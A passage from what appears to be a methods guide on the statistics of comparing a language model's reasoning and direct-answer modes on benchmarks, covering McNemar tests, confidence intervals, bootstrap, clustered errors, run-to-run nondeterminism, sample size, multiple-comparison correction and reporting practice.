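If the result is above 1, the p-value is 1. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05. The split of 63 to 31 between IRIS+ and TOWN+ gives p = 0.0013. The split of 51 to 40 between IRIS+ and the five-answer vote gives p = 0.29, so IRIS+ has no clear lead there. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses this exact test to compare its Yiddish language model with Llama.

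An older version of the test uses an approximation that is easy to calculate by hand. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the formula as (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) and compares the result with the chi-square distribution. With b = 63 and c = 31, the statistic is 10.2 and p is 0.0014, almost the same as the exact p-value.

The approximation is less reliable when there are few discordant items. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a test of knowledge about MRI scanners, therefore uses the exact test for fewer than 25 discordant items and the approximation for 25 or more. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, follows nearly the same rule. The exact test runs almost instantly even for thousands of items, so evaluators could just as well use it every time.

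### The Qwen3-32B holdout

Nie and colleagues' small test of Qwen3-32B was a paired comparison of the two modes. They chose three separate sets of GSM8K questions before running the model and used a different token cap for each set.

| Cap | Questions | Direct, right | Reasoning, right | Only direct right | Only reasoning right | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 120 | 118 | 72 | 46 | 0 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
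| 1,024 tokens | 60 | 59 | 53 | 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 2,048 tokens | 40 | 37 | 37 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

When all m discordant items favour the same mode, the p-value formula reduces to 2 × (1/2)ᵐ. For the 46 discordant items at 512 tokens, this gives 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴, so chance can't explain the lead of direct answers. For the six at 1,024 tokens, it gives 0.031, which just reaches significance; five would have given 0.0625. The paired interval at 1,024 tokens, 2.4 to 17.6 points, leaves the size of the lead very uncertain.

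At 2,048 tokens, the two modes tie and p is 1. With only two discordant items, even a 2–0 split would have given p = 0.5, so the test could not have found a significant difference. The result therefore doesn't show that the modes are equally accurate. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that this row is too small to show which mode is more accurate, and use it only to point out that reasoning needed about four times as many tokens for the same score.

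With 40 questions, the interval around a tie is wide. The formula from the discordant counts gives −6.9 to 6.9 points, but it isn't reliable with two discordant items. Newcombe's interval is a better choice because it combines the Wilson intervals of the two scores and adjusts for their correlation. It gives roughly −11 to 11 points. Qwen3-8B's two modes also tied at 2,048 tokens, but on all 1,319 GSM8K questions, and even an unpaired interval for that tie extends only about 2 points either way.

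A p-value can be 1 even when the answers differ. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 twice on the same 18 flawed cases. The model rejected nine the first time and eight the second, and p was 1, but its verdict changed on seven cases. Four changes went one way and three the other, so the total changed by only one.

An evaluator who wants to claim that two modes are equally accurate should decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, such as 2 points. The claim is justified if the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin.

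### Comparing an interval with another score

Nie and colleagues report that IRIS scored 74.0% on MATH-500, with an interval of 70.0% to 77.7%, while direct answers capped at 2,048 tokens scored 68.4%. They point out that the bottom of the interval is "well above" 68.4% and treat this as evidence that IRIS is better.

This treats 68.4% as a fixed target, but it is also an estimate from 500 questions. Its Wilson interval, 64.2% to 72.3%, overlaps with the interval for IRIS. The unpaired interval for the 5.6-point difference runs from almost exactly zero to 11.2 points (p = 0.05), so the result is borderline.

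A paired test would probably favour IRIS more clearly. IRIS leads by 28 problems, which would be significant with up to about 190 discordant problems. It kept its initial direct answer on 216 of the 500 problems, and it should agree with direct-answer mode on nearly all of those. The discordant total could exceed 190 only if about two-thirds of the remaining 284 problems were discordant, which seems very unlikely. The conclusion is therefore probably right, although the comparison with 68.4% doesn't establish it.

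Two scores can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap, though some people assume they can't. The Wilson intervals for IRIS+ and TOWN+ are 75.0% to 82.2% and 68.3% to 76.1%, which overlap by about a point, but the paired test gives p = 0.0013. The interval for the difference is the one that matters for a comparison, because the separate intervals show only how precise each score is.

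### When a small lead looks like a crossover

Reasoning mode first led in the MATH-500 sweep at a cap of 4,096 tokens, scoring 71.0% to direct answering's 68.6%. Nie and colleagues write that reasoning "finally surpasses" direct answering there, as their formula for the crossover cap predicts. But the lead is only 12 questions out of 500, and they don't report how many questions were discordant.

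The paired interval excludes zero only if 12 is more than 1.96 × √(b + c − 12²/500), which requires the number of discordant items, b + c, to be below about 38. The exact test is a little stricter: p would be 0.043 with 30 discordant items split 21 to 9, but just above 0.05 with 32 split 22 to 10.

The real number of discordant questions was probably much higher. The two MATH-500 comparisons in the earlier table had 91 and 94. Even two runs of direct-answer mode at the same cap disagreed on 29 of 200 questions, a rate that would give about 72 in 500. With 90 discordant questions, the interval would be −1.3 to 6.1 points and p would be about 0.25.

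Direct answers have a clear lead of 13.6 points at 2,048 tokens, with an unpaired interval of 7.6 to 19.6. The results therefore support a crossover somewhere above 2,048 tokens, but it could be above 4,096.

The crossover on BIG-Bench Hard is also less certain than it looks from the scores. Direct answers lead by 1.4 points at 1,024 tokens, but the unpaired interval for that difference is −2.1 to 4.9, so the curves may already have crossed by then.

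Nie and colleagues describe their runs of the two modes as independent evaluations, not paired comparisons. However, both modes answered the same questions, so anyone with the saved results could match them by question and count the discordant items, even though the modes ran at different times.

### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by simulation. It treats the benchmark as a stand-in for the larger pool of questions and repeatedly draws new samples from it. To compare two modes, a program follows these steps:

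1. Draw n questions at random from the n in the benchmark, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate both modes' scores on that same sample and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
4. Sort the differences and take the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% as the ends of the interval.

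Using the same sample for both modes keeps the results paired. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) does this with 1,000 samples. It also averages each model's results over several training runs before subtracting.

Nie and colleagues give one paired-bootstrap interval for the gap between the two modes. On MATH-500 with a cap of 1,024 tokens, direct answers led by 41.8 points, with an interval of 36.4 to 47.0. The unpaired formula gives 36.3 to 47.3, so pairing barely narrowed the interval. Nearly all the reasoning runs were truncated at this cap, and many were also truncated in the GSM8K comparison, where pairing made no difference.

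For right-or-wrong scores on a large benchmark, the bootstrap gives almost the same interval as the formula based on discordant counts. Miller therefore considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the measure is complicated. It is more useful for measures with no simple formula, such as the extra tokens needed for each additional correct answer.

The evaluator should look at the whole set of simulated results. The estimate of 78,000 extra tokens per additional MATH-500 problem solved is based on reasoning's 12-question lead. If 90 questions were discordant, about a tenth of the samples would show no gain or a loss. The number of extra tokens per additional correct answer is meaningless in those samples, so separate intervals for the gain in accuracy and the extra tokens are clearer.

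### Questions that come in groups

All the methods so far assume that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage or translating one problem into several languages. If a model misunderstands a passage, it may get all the questions about it wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Suppose a benchmark has 20 passages with five questions each. Reasoning mode gets ten questions right that direct-answer mode gets wrong, the reverse never happens, and the modes agree on the other 90. If the questions were independent, the 10-point lead would have an interval of 4.1 to 15.9 points, and the exact test would give p = 0.002. But if all ten wins came from the same two passages, the evaluator would have only two separate pieces of evidence that reasoning helps.

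Clustered standard errors allow for this. For each question, subtract the average difference between the modes from that question's own difference. Add the results within each passage and square each passage's total. Then add up the squares, take the square root and divide by n. In the invented example, the two passages where reasoning won have totals of 4.5 and the other 18 have totals of −0.5, so the standard error is

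√(2 × 4.5² + 18 × 0.5²) / 100 = 6.7 points

The interval becomes −3.1 to 23.1 points, and the evaluator can no longer be confident that reasoning helps on other passages.

The correction can also matter a great deal on real benchmarks. Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models' scores on three of them.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error compared with ordinary error |
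|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 times |
| MGSM (arithmetic in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 times |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 times |

Variance is the square of the standard error, so DROP's 9,622 questions provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. These figures are for single scores. The correction for the difference between two modes could be larger or smaller, because some of a passage's difficulty cancels when both modes answer questions about it.

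The bootstrap can handle groups by drawing whole passages instead of single questions, as Chandrahas's library does. The ordinary McNemar test doesn't adjust for groups and can give a p-value far too small. Repeated answers to one question also form a group, even if the questions are independent.

### Small benchmarks

On a small benchmark, even a large lead may not be statistically significant. In the exact McNemar test, a lead of five questions or fewer is never significant at the 0.05 level, because a 5–0 split gives p = 0.0625 and any further questions that only one mode answers correctly raise p. On the 30-question AIME exam, a mode therefore needs to lead by at least six questions, or 20 percentage points, in a single run. Iacobacci and colleagues' best method solved 24 of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 20 for a single reasoning trace. Even if the best method had solved every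 problem that the single trace did, p would be 0.125.

Researchers disagree about how to calculate intervals on such benchmarks. Miller recommends formulas based on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. These include the simple formula for one score and the paired formula for a difference. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that such formulas usually make the intervals too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred questions.

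Bowyer and colleagues tested this on simulated benchmarks with known true accuracy. They drew 100 accuracies at random and, for each one, generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes from 3 to 100 questions. At 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap's intervals were also too narrow, because it only resamples the observed results. For example, if a model answers every question correctly, every bootstrap sample has 100% accuracy.

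For a single score, they recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After S correct answers out of n, the updated distribution for the accuracy is Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S), and the interval covers its middle 95%. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 83.9% to 99.9%, nearly the same as the Wilson interval.

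Their Bayesian method for a paired difference takes more computation. It draws 10,000 random combinations of two accuracies and a correlation, then gives more weight to the combinations that better predict the observed right and wrong answers. The interval covers the middle 95% of the weighted differences between the two accuracies. In the simulations with few questions, all the non-Bayesian methods they tested for paired comparisons performed much worse.

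A common objection to Bayesian methods is that the starting assumption affects the result. Bowyer and colleagues reply that their starting assumption favours no particular accuracy. They also simulated models that were mostly strong or mostly weak, and found that the Bayesian intervals were generally at least as reliable as those based on the central limit theorem. Both sides agree that the theorem works for large benchmarks. For IRIS's 370 correct answers out of 500, using the Wilson interval instead of the simple formula moves each end by about 0.2 percentage points or less.

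The disagreement matters more for benchmarks with at most a few hundred questions. Miller says the central limit theorem needs a large number of questions, but also applies it to HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends, gave intervals that were too narrow on small benchmarks. Only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups of questions was reliable at every size they tested.

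When comparing modes, the number of discordant items, which one mode gets right and the other gets wrong, matters as well as the number of questions. If two modes agreed on all 500 questions, the paired formula would give an interval of zero width. The exact McNemar test avoids this part of the dispute because it doesn't rely on the central limit theorem, though it still assumes the questions are independent.

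Later work has supported some of the criticism of the theorem but also found limits to the Bayesian alternative. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) endorses Bayesian intervals for small benchmarks, citing what appears to be the same study. Arawjo ran separate simulations for tests with fewer than 100 questions and also warns against the bootstrap. But he reports that a Bayesian method for paired right-or-wrong results, apparently the one from Bowyer and colleagues, performs worse beyond about 125 questions.

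This conflicts with Bowyer and colleagues' claim that their recommended methods do no worse than the usual formulas on large benchmarks. The reason may be that more questions narrow the range of plausible accuracies, so fewer of the 10,000 random combinations fall inside it. If so, drawing more combinations might fix the problem. Newcombe's interval is a reasonable alternative at any benchmark size, although it is harder to calculate than the simple formula.

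Evaluators with results from many language models can also use a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), NIST applied this approach to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks and found that it could measure uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that don't use such a model. Two modes of one language model provide much less information about each question's difficulty, so the gain would probably be smaller.

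None of these methods corrects for a biased grader. If a language model marks the answers and tends to give higher marks to longer or more confident ones, it may give reasoning mode an unfair advantage, and a larger benchmark would only make that advantage look more certain. Arawjo shows that this can produce a highly significant result that is entirely false, even when the grader usually agrees with humans. He recommends having people mark a sample of the answers, estimating the grader's bias from that sample, and correcting both the difference and its interval.

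## Allowing for repeated runs, sample size and many comparisons

A paired test can show that two sets of answers differ by more than chance, but not that the mode caused the difference. For example, Nie and colleagues found 29 discordant items out of 200 between two direct-answer runs. Both runs used Qwen3-8B on the same MATH-500 problems, with greedy decoding and the same token cap, but one scored 69.5% and the other 60.0%. The discordant items split 24 to 5, which gives p = 0.0005 on McNemar's test. If one set of answers had come from reasoning mode, this would have looked like strong evidence of a difference between the modes.

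Nie and colleagues blame hardware, but they label both runs as using A100s, the same type of graphics processor (GPU). Small numerical differences should also change answers from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right, so they don't easily explain a 24–5 split. The runs came from separate experiments, and a difference in the prompt or the answer extraction seems a more likely cause.

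They also compared two types of GPU. On 200 problems, their IRIS method, with 2,048 tokens for reasoning, scored 67.5% on an A100 and 73.0% on an H800, a gap of 11 problems. If the two runs disagreed on 29 problems, as the direct-answer runs did, p would be about 0.06, so the gap could be chance. A later H800 run on the same problems also scored 73.0%, so an evaluator who had repeated the test only on that machine would have concluded that the score didn't vary.

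### Why identical requests get different answers

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a result that rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 leaves it at 1.

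The order of addition depends partly on the batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a GPU repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result every time. On a shared server, however, the batch size changes with other users' requests, which changes how the GPU splits up its sums, so two runs on the same type of GPU can differ. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) calls this batch-size effect the largest source of variation and describes software that gives the same results at any batch size. Driver and library versions can matter too, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which cites earlier work in which accuracy at temperature 0 varied by double-digit percentages between runs.

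### Whether long traces suffer more

Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two ordinary ones with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the set-ups, in percentage points. The last column shows the standard deviation of the length of replies to the same question.

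| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench (easy) | Reply length on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 | 1.67 | 9,190 tokens |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 | 2.31 | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 119 tokens |

The reasoning models varied more on all three benchmarks, though only slightly more on MATH-500, probably because a reasoning model often has two almost equally probable next tokens. In one example, "know" and "have" had probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91% in one run, and 46.64% and 46.65% in another, so greedy decoding picked a different word each time. Everything after that word could then differ. A long trace has more places where this can happen.

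A different trace does not necessarily lead to a different answer. On MATH-500, the 7B reasoning model's text diverged between set-ups on more than 90% of the problems, but its accuracy varied by only about one percentage point.

These results are good evidence that long traces are more fragile, but they don't measure the size of the effect for two modes of one model. The models were trained differently, and the reasoning models could generate up to 32,768 tokens while the ordinary models were capped at 2,048, which limited how much the ordinary models' output lengths could vary. The ordinary models probably also got very few AIME questions right, which leaves less room for their accuracy to vary.

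Using 32-bit arithmetic nearly eliminated the variation but doubled memory use and running time, so Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full 32-bit arithmetic, and its results were almost as repeatable.

Repeatable output helps evaluators find bugs and check someone else's results. It doesn't make a score more representative, because a tiny difference in probability still decides a near-tie between two words. Yuan and colleagues recommend random sampling with several runs when the evaluator has enough computing power, and 32-bit arithmetic for a single greedy run.

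### Variation between questions and within a question

Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes two sources of random variation in a benchmark score. Prediction noise is variation in a model's answers to the same question, as when it gets a problem right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since another equally suitable set might have been easier or harder.

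Suppose a model answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ, and the average of these probabilities is p. The variance of one answer to a randomly chosen question is then

p(1 − p) = average of (pᵢ − p)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The term with the square is the data variance, and the last term is the prediction variance. Averaging K independent runs of every question divides only the prediction variance by K. With n questions,

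standard error = √[(data variance + prediction variance / K) / n]

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for this formula. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B model averaged 28.7% on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The total standard error of one run is √(0.287 × 0.713 / 30), or 8.3 points. Removing the 4.8 points of prediction noise (by subtracting the squares) leaves 6.7 points of data noise. Averaging ten runs cuts the prediction noise to 1.5 points, but the total standard error falls only from 8.3 to 6.9 points.

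Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks this small. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 random seeds, but 15 is too high. The standard deviation on a 30-question benchmark is largest when a model has a 50% chance on each question, and even then it is only 9.1 points. No standard deviation in their results table exceeds 9.0, so the 15 points may be the gap between the best and worst runs.

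An average of fewer than ten runs can still be very noisy. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two sets of five runs on AIME 2025 can give different impressions of performance. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard deviation of 3.2 points.

### What repeated runs add to a paired comparison

Repeated runs help more when the evaluator compares two modes on the same questions, because pairing cancels much of the data noise but none of the prediction noise. Wang measured both kinds for many pairs of models and found that prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH-500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. The next table assumes it is exactly half.

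| Runs per question in each mode | Standard error, compared with one run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 10 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 45% |

Running four times as many questions once each would halve the standard error, a larger reduction than running the original questions four times would give. New questions are the better use of compute when they are available, because they reduce both the noise from the choice of questions and the noise from randomness in the model's answers. Most benchmarks have a fixed set of questions, though, which leaves repeated runs as the only option.

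Wang estimates that, for models that solve about half the problems in the HumanEval coding test, a difference must be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison of single runs. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Repeated runs could help less when comparing two modes of one model. If reasoning reliably helps on some questions and reliably hurts on others, the difference between the modes varies a lot from question to question, and more repeats will not reduce that variation.

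### Analysing repeated runs

The simplest correct method reduces the repeated runs to one number per question. For each question, the evaluator calculates the share of correct runs in each mode and subtracts one share from the other. The average of these n differences is the estimate, and their standard deviation divided by √n is its standard error. A bootstrap that resamples whole questions gives about the same interval. Carlon and colleagues used this kind of bootstrap in their test of a concise instruction, which had eight runs per question.

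Treating ten runs of 500 questions as 5,000 separate questions is a mistake, because it divides the data noise by ten as well. With the noise ratio in the table above, the resulting interval would be about 40% too narrow.

The opposite mistake is to use only the spread between runs as the error bar. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, for doing this. Suppose one model always gets the same 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another always gets the same 52. Neither score changes between runs, so the error bars would have zero width. But a new set of 100 questions could easily move either score by five points, so the two-point lead is very weak evidence that the second model is better.

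Evaluators should save the result of every question in every run, not only the totals. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, estimates of prediction noise from the run totals had about 500 times the variance of estimates from the individual answers.

Separating prediction noise from data noise requires a correction when there are few runs. Averages over five runs still contain a fifth of the prediction variance, so their spread overstates the data noise. In Wang's test on MATH-500, leaving out the correction gave errors of about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions. The correction is for planning future tests. The interval for the averaged result should still include the remaining prediction noise, because that noise is part of the result.

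Repeated runs don't remove a fixed difference between two set-ups. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters and found that AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another, even after averaging several seeds. Some of this spread is chance. If each score averaged ten runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, five such scores would typically span about 4 points from chance alone. The rest may reflect the hardware or software.

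Both modes should therefore run on the same machines with the same software, and the evaluator should alternate between them so that changes in server load affect both. Comparing two batches of runs in the same mode is also useful. If two direct-answer batches differ by several points, as Nie and colleagues' did, the evaluator should find out why before attributing a similar gap between modes to reasoning.

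### How many questions a comparison needs

A test's power is its chance of finding a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. Evaluators often aim for 80%. Let q be the share of discordant questions and δ the true difference in accuracy. With one run per question in each mode, the standard error of the difference is √[(q − δ²)/n].

The result is significant if the observed difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of tests to pass that threshold, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Setting δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

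n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − δ²) / δ²

For a 3-point difference with 15% discordant questions, n = 7.84 × (0.15 − 0.0009) / 0.0009, or about 1,300. The exact McNemar test needs slightly more. Rearranging the formula gives the smallest true difference that each benchmark has an 80% chance of detecting, shown in the next table.

| Benchmark | Questions | 15% discordant | 30% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
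| AIME | 30 | impossible | about 25 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 7.6 points | 10.7 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 4.8 points | 6.8 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 3.0 points | 4.2 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 1.0 point | 1.4 points |

If 15% of questions are discordant, an AIME exam has only four or five such questions, fewer than the six the exact test requires. The 25-point figure is rough because the formula is unreliable for so few questions.

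The assumption of 15% discordance may be optimistic. Nie and colleagues' two direct-answer runs were discordant on 14.5% of the problems even though the mode was the same. Reliably detecting the 2.4-point lead they found for reasoning on MATH-500 would take about 2,400 questions if 18% were discordant, which is close to the rate in their other comparisons on that benchmark.

A small pilot is the best way to estimate q. Without one, the evaluator can use Wang's rule of thumb that the variance of a paired difference is roughly p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of either model. The rule works well for Nie and colleagues' comparison of IRIS+ and TOWN+, where the average accuracy of 75.6% gives a variance of 0.184, the same as the variance calculated from the discordant counts. It fails for direct answers and truncated reasoning on GSM8K, where it predicts 0.18 but the variance was 0.34. The rule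 is therefore risky when a cap cuts off many runs in one mode.

Repeated runs reduce the number of questions needed. With K runs per mode, q − δ² in the formula is replaced by the data variance plus 1/K times the prediction variance. For the same 3-point difference, with 15% discordant questions and the same ratio of prediction noise to data noise as before, five runs per mode would reduce the number needed from 1,300 to about 470, so MATH-500 would be large enough. Even with unlimited runs, the comparison would require about 260 questions, more than GPQA Diamond has.

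The value of δ should be the smallest difference that would change the evaluator's decision. With enough runs, even a consistent difference between 60% and 61% becomes statistically significant, but for many products a gain of that size would not justify using several times as many tokens.

### Correcting for many comparisons

An evaluator who tests two modes on five benchmarks at seven caps makes 35 comparisons. Even if the modes were equally accurate in all of them, an average of 1.75 comparisons would be significant at the 0.05 level. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95³⁵, or 83%.

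Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, whether or not the comparisons are independent. It works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/35, the next with 0.05/34, then 0.05/33, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Only the results before it count as significant.

Wang and colleagues (a different Wang) compared the outside reader Jev with forced answers after 1,500 tokens on 35 model-benchmark pairs. Before correction for multiple comparisons, Jev was significantly better on 21 pairs. Holm's correction reduced this to 17 with bootstrap tests and 14 with another paired test. With the bootstrap tests, the 17th smallest p-value was at most 0.05/19 (0.0026), and the 18th was above 0.05/18 (0.0028).

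The four to seven pairings that dropped out all still show a difference in the same direction, but each is too weak to count as evidence on its own after a search through 35 results. This does not show that the two modes are equally accurate in those pairings. The safer count to quote is 14, because bootstrap intervals can be too narrow on small benchmarks and one of the five benchmarks had only 198 questions.

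Corrected bootstrap tests also need many resamples. Holm's strictest threshold here is 0.0014. With 2,000 resamples, a two-sided p-value that small means that the difference was reversed in only one resample, so one more or less could change whether the result is significant. Wang and colleagues used 100,000 resamples for these tests, which raises that count to about 71.

Confidence intervals can also be widened to allow for many comparisons. Carlon and colleagues tested eight instructions at two stopping points, for 16 comparisons. The concise instruction produced a gain of 3.8 points, with an ordinary 95% interval of 2.1 to 5.6. Simultaneous intervals are wide enough that all 16 contain their true values 95% of the time. The simultaneous interval for this gain was 1.7 to 6.0 points, which is still well above zero.

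Choosing one main comparison before the test avoids most of the problem of making many comparisons. A buyer limited to 2,048 tokens can choose that cap and one benchmark in advance, test the difference between the two modes at the usual significance threshold, and treat results at other caps as exploratory. Picking the cap with the largest gap after seeing the results and reporting its uncorrected p-value would overstate the evidence.

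### Showing that two modes perform alike

To claim that two modes are equally accurate, an evaluator has to show that the difference is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests. With a margin of 2 points, the evaluator must reject both the hypothesis that reasoning is worse by 2 points or more and the hypothesis that it is better by 2 points or more, each with p below 0.05. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between −2 and 2 points. Using the 95% interval instead is a little stricter.

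Carlon and colleagues came close to such a result when they tested whether a stated token limit helps more if it matches the real stopping point. Matching changed accuracy by −0.2 points (95% interval −1.0 to 0.6) for one kind of prompt and by 0.1 points (−0.6 to 0.8) for another. They note that both intervals lie within about a point of zero but say that this is not an equivalence test. Both results would have passed if they had set a margin of 1 point beforehand and failed if they had set half a point, so choosing the margin after seeing the data proves little.

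Equivalence usually takes more questions than people expect. If the modes really are equally accurate, an 80% chance of passing requires

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × q / margin²

If 15% of questions are discordant and the margin is 2 points, this requires about 3,200 questions with one run each. MATH-500 would be large enough only if at most about 2% of its questions were discordant. Averaging several runs lowers this requirement too.

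Passing the test doesn't explain why two scores are close. When Wang and colleagues raised the reasoning limit to 64,000 tokens, Jev, the two versions of Luna and forced answering all scored within 0.1 points of one another. Nearly every run finished within that limit, and all four methods kept the reasoning model's own answer. Two modes can also tie just because a benchmark is so easy that both get almost everything right.

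## Reporting a comparison and checking a published one

Readers need the counts behind the scores to check a claim that two modes tie or that one leads. Nie and colleagues' paper makes several doubtful claims, but it is still useful because it reports enough for readers to see why they are doubtful: the shares of finished runs, the average token counts and some of the discordant counts.

### What to report

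To judge or repeat a comparison, a reader needs:

- the exact model version, the provider, the dates of the runs, and the setting or prompt that switched reasoning on or off
- the prompts and sampling settings for each mode
- the token cap, and whether it covers the trace, the visible reply or both
- the average tokens spent in each mode, split into trace, visible reply and answer recovery, with any re-read tokens listed separately
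- the share of truncated runs in each mode at each cap
- the extraction rules, how many answers each rule found in each mode, and how the evaluator scored runs with no answer
- the number of questions and the number of runs per question
- the discordant counts, the difference between the modes with its interval, and which comparison the evaluator chose in advance as the main one
- a file of results for every question and run.

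The results file is the most valuable item to report, because readers can use it to calculate many of the others. Each row needs the question's number, the mode, the tokens spent, the reason the run stopped, the extracted answer and whether that answer was right. Ten runs of 500 questions in two modes make only 10,000 rows. If the questions have to stay private, their numbers are enough to match results across modes for a paired test.

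### A specimen results table

This table uses invented numbers for one model that answered 500 questions once in each mode. The evaluator saved each output under a cap of 16,384 tokens, then cut it at 2,048 to get the results for the lower cap. In both modes, the evaluator forced an answer of up to 20 tokens whenever a run was truncated.

| Invented data | Direct, cap 2,048 | Reasoning, cap 2,048 | Direct, cap 16,384 | Reasoning, cap 16,384 |
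|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated runs | 10 (2.0%) | 240 (48.0%) | 0 | 8 (1.6%) |
| Mean tokens, trace | 0 | 1,534 | 0 | 3,720 |
| Mean tokens, visible reply | 610 | 94 | 640 | 185 |
| Mean tokens, forced answers | 0.2 | 5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Finished runs with no readable answer (counted wrong) | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Right answers from finished runs | 345 | 234 | 350 | 409 |
| Right answers from forced answers | 2 | 72 | 0 | 2 |
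| Accuracy, all runs | 69.4% | 61.2% | 70.0% | 82.2% |
| Questions right only in this mode | 93 | 52 | 24 | 85 |
| Reasoning minus direct, in points (95% interval) | | −8.2 (−12.9 to −3.5) | | +12.2 (8.2 to 16.2) |

Readers with different needs can use different rows. A developer whose product stops at 2,048 tokens and can't force an answer should look only at finished runs, where direct answers lead by 22.2 points instead of 8.2. A buyer with no tight cap can calculate that reasoning gets 61 more questions right for about 1.6 million extra tokens, or roughly 27,000 per additional correct answer. A researcher can see that reasoning used six times as many tokens as direct answering at the higher cap, so the 12.2-point lead doesn't show that a reasoning trace is better than a vote over several direct answers.

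### Official guidance

Official guidance covers much of the list. In its July 2026 guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, tells evaluators to report the reasoning effort next to the results. It also asks them to record the provider, model version, code version and number of trials, keep full logs, and give standard errors or intervals. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision.

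The guide's suggested split between tuning and test questions would suit a comparison of modes badly. As a starting point, it proposes using 70% to 80% of a benchmark's questions to tune prompts and settings, and only 20% to 30% for the final score. On MATH-500, that would leave 100 to 150 questions for the final test. If 15% of them were discordant, the smallest reliably detectable difference would be about 9 points with 150 questions and between 10 and 11 with 100, compared with 4.8 points with all 500. The guide does call the percentages a rule of thumb, says the absolute size of each set matters more, and refers readers to the UK AI Security Institute for details. A few dozen pilot questions are usually enough to set up two modes, and the rest should go to the test.

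NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, which was open for public comment until 31 March 2026, has a part on analysing and reporting results. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond what a benchmark covers.

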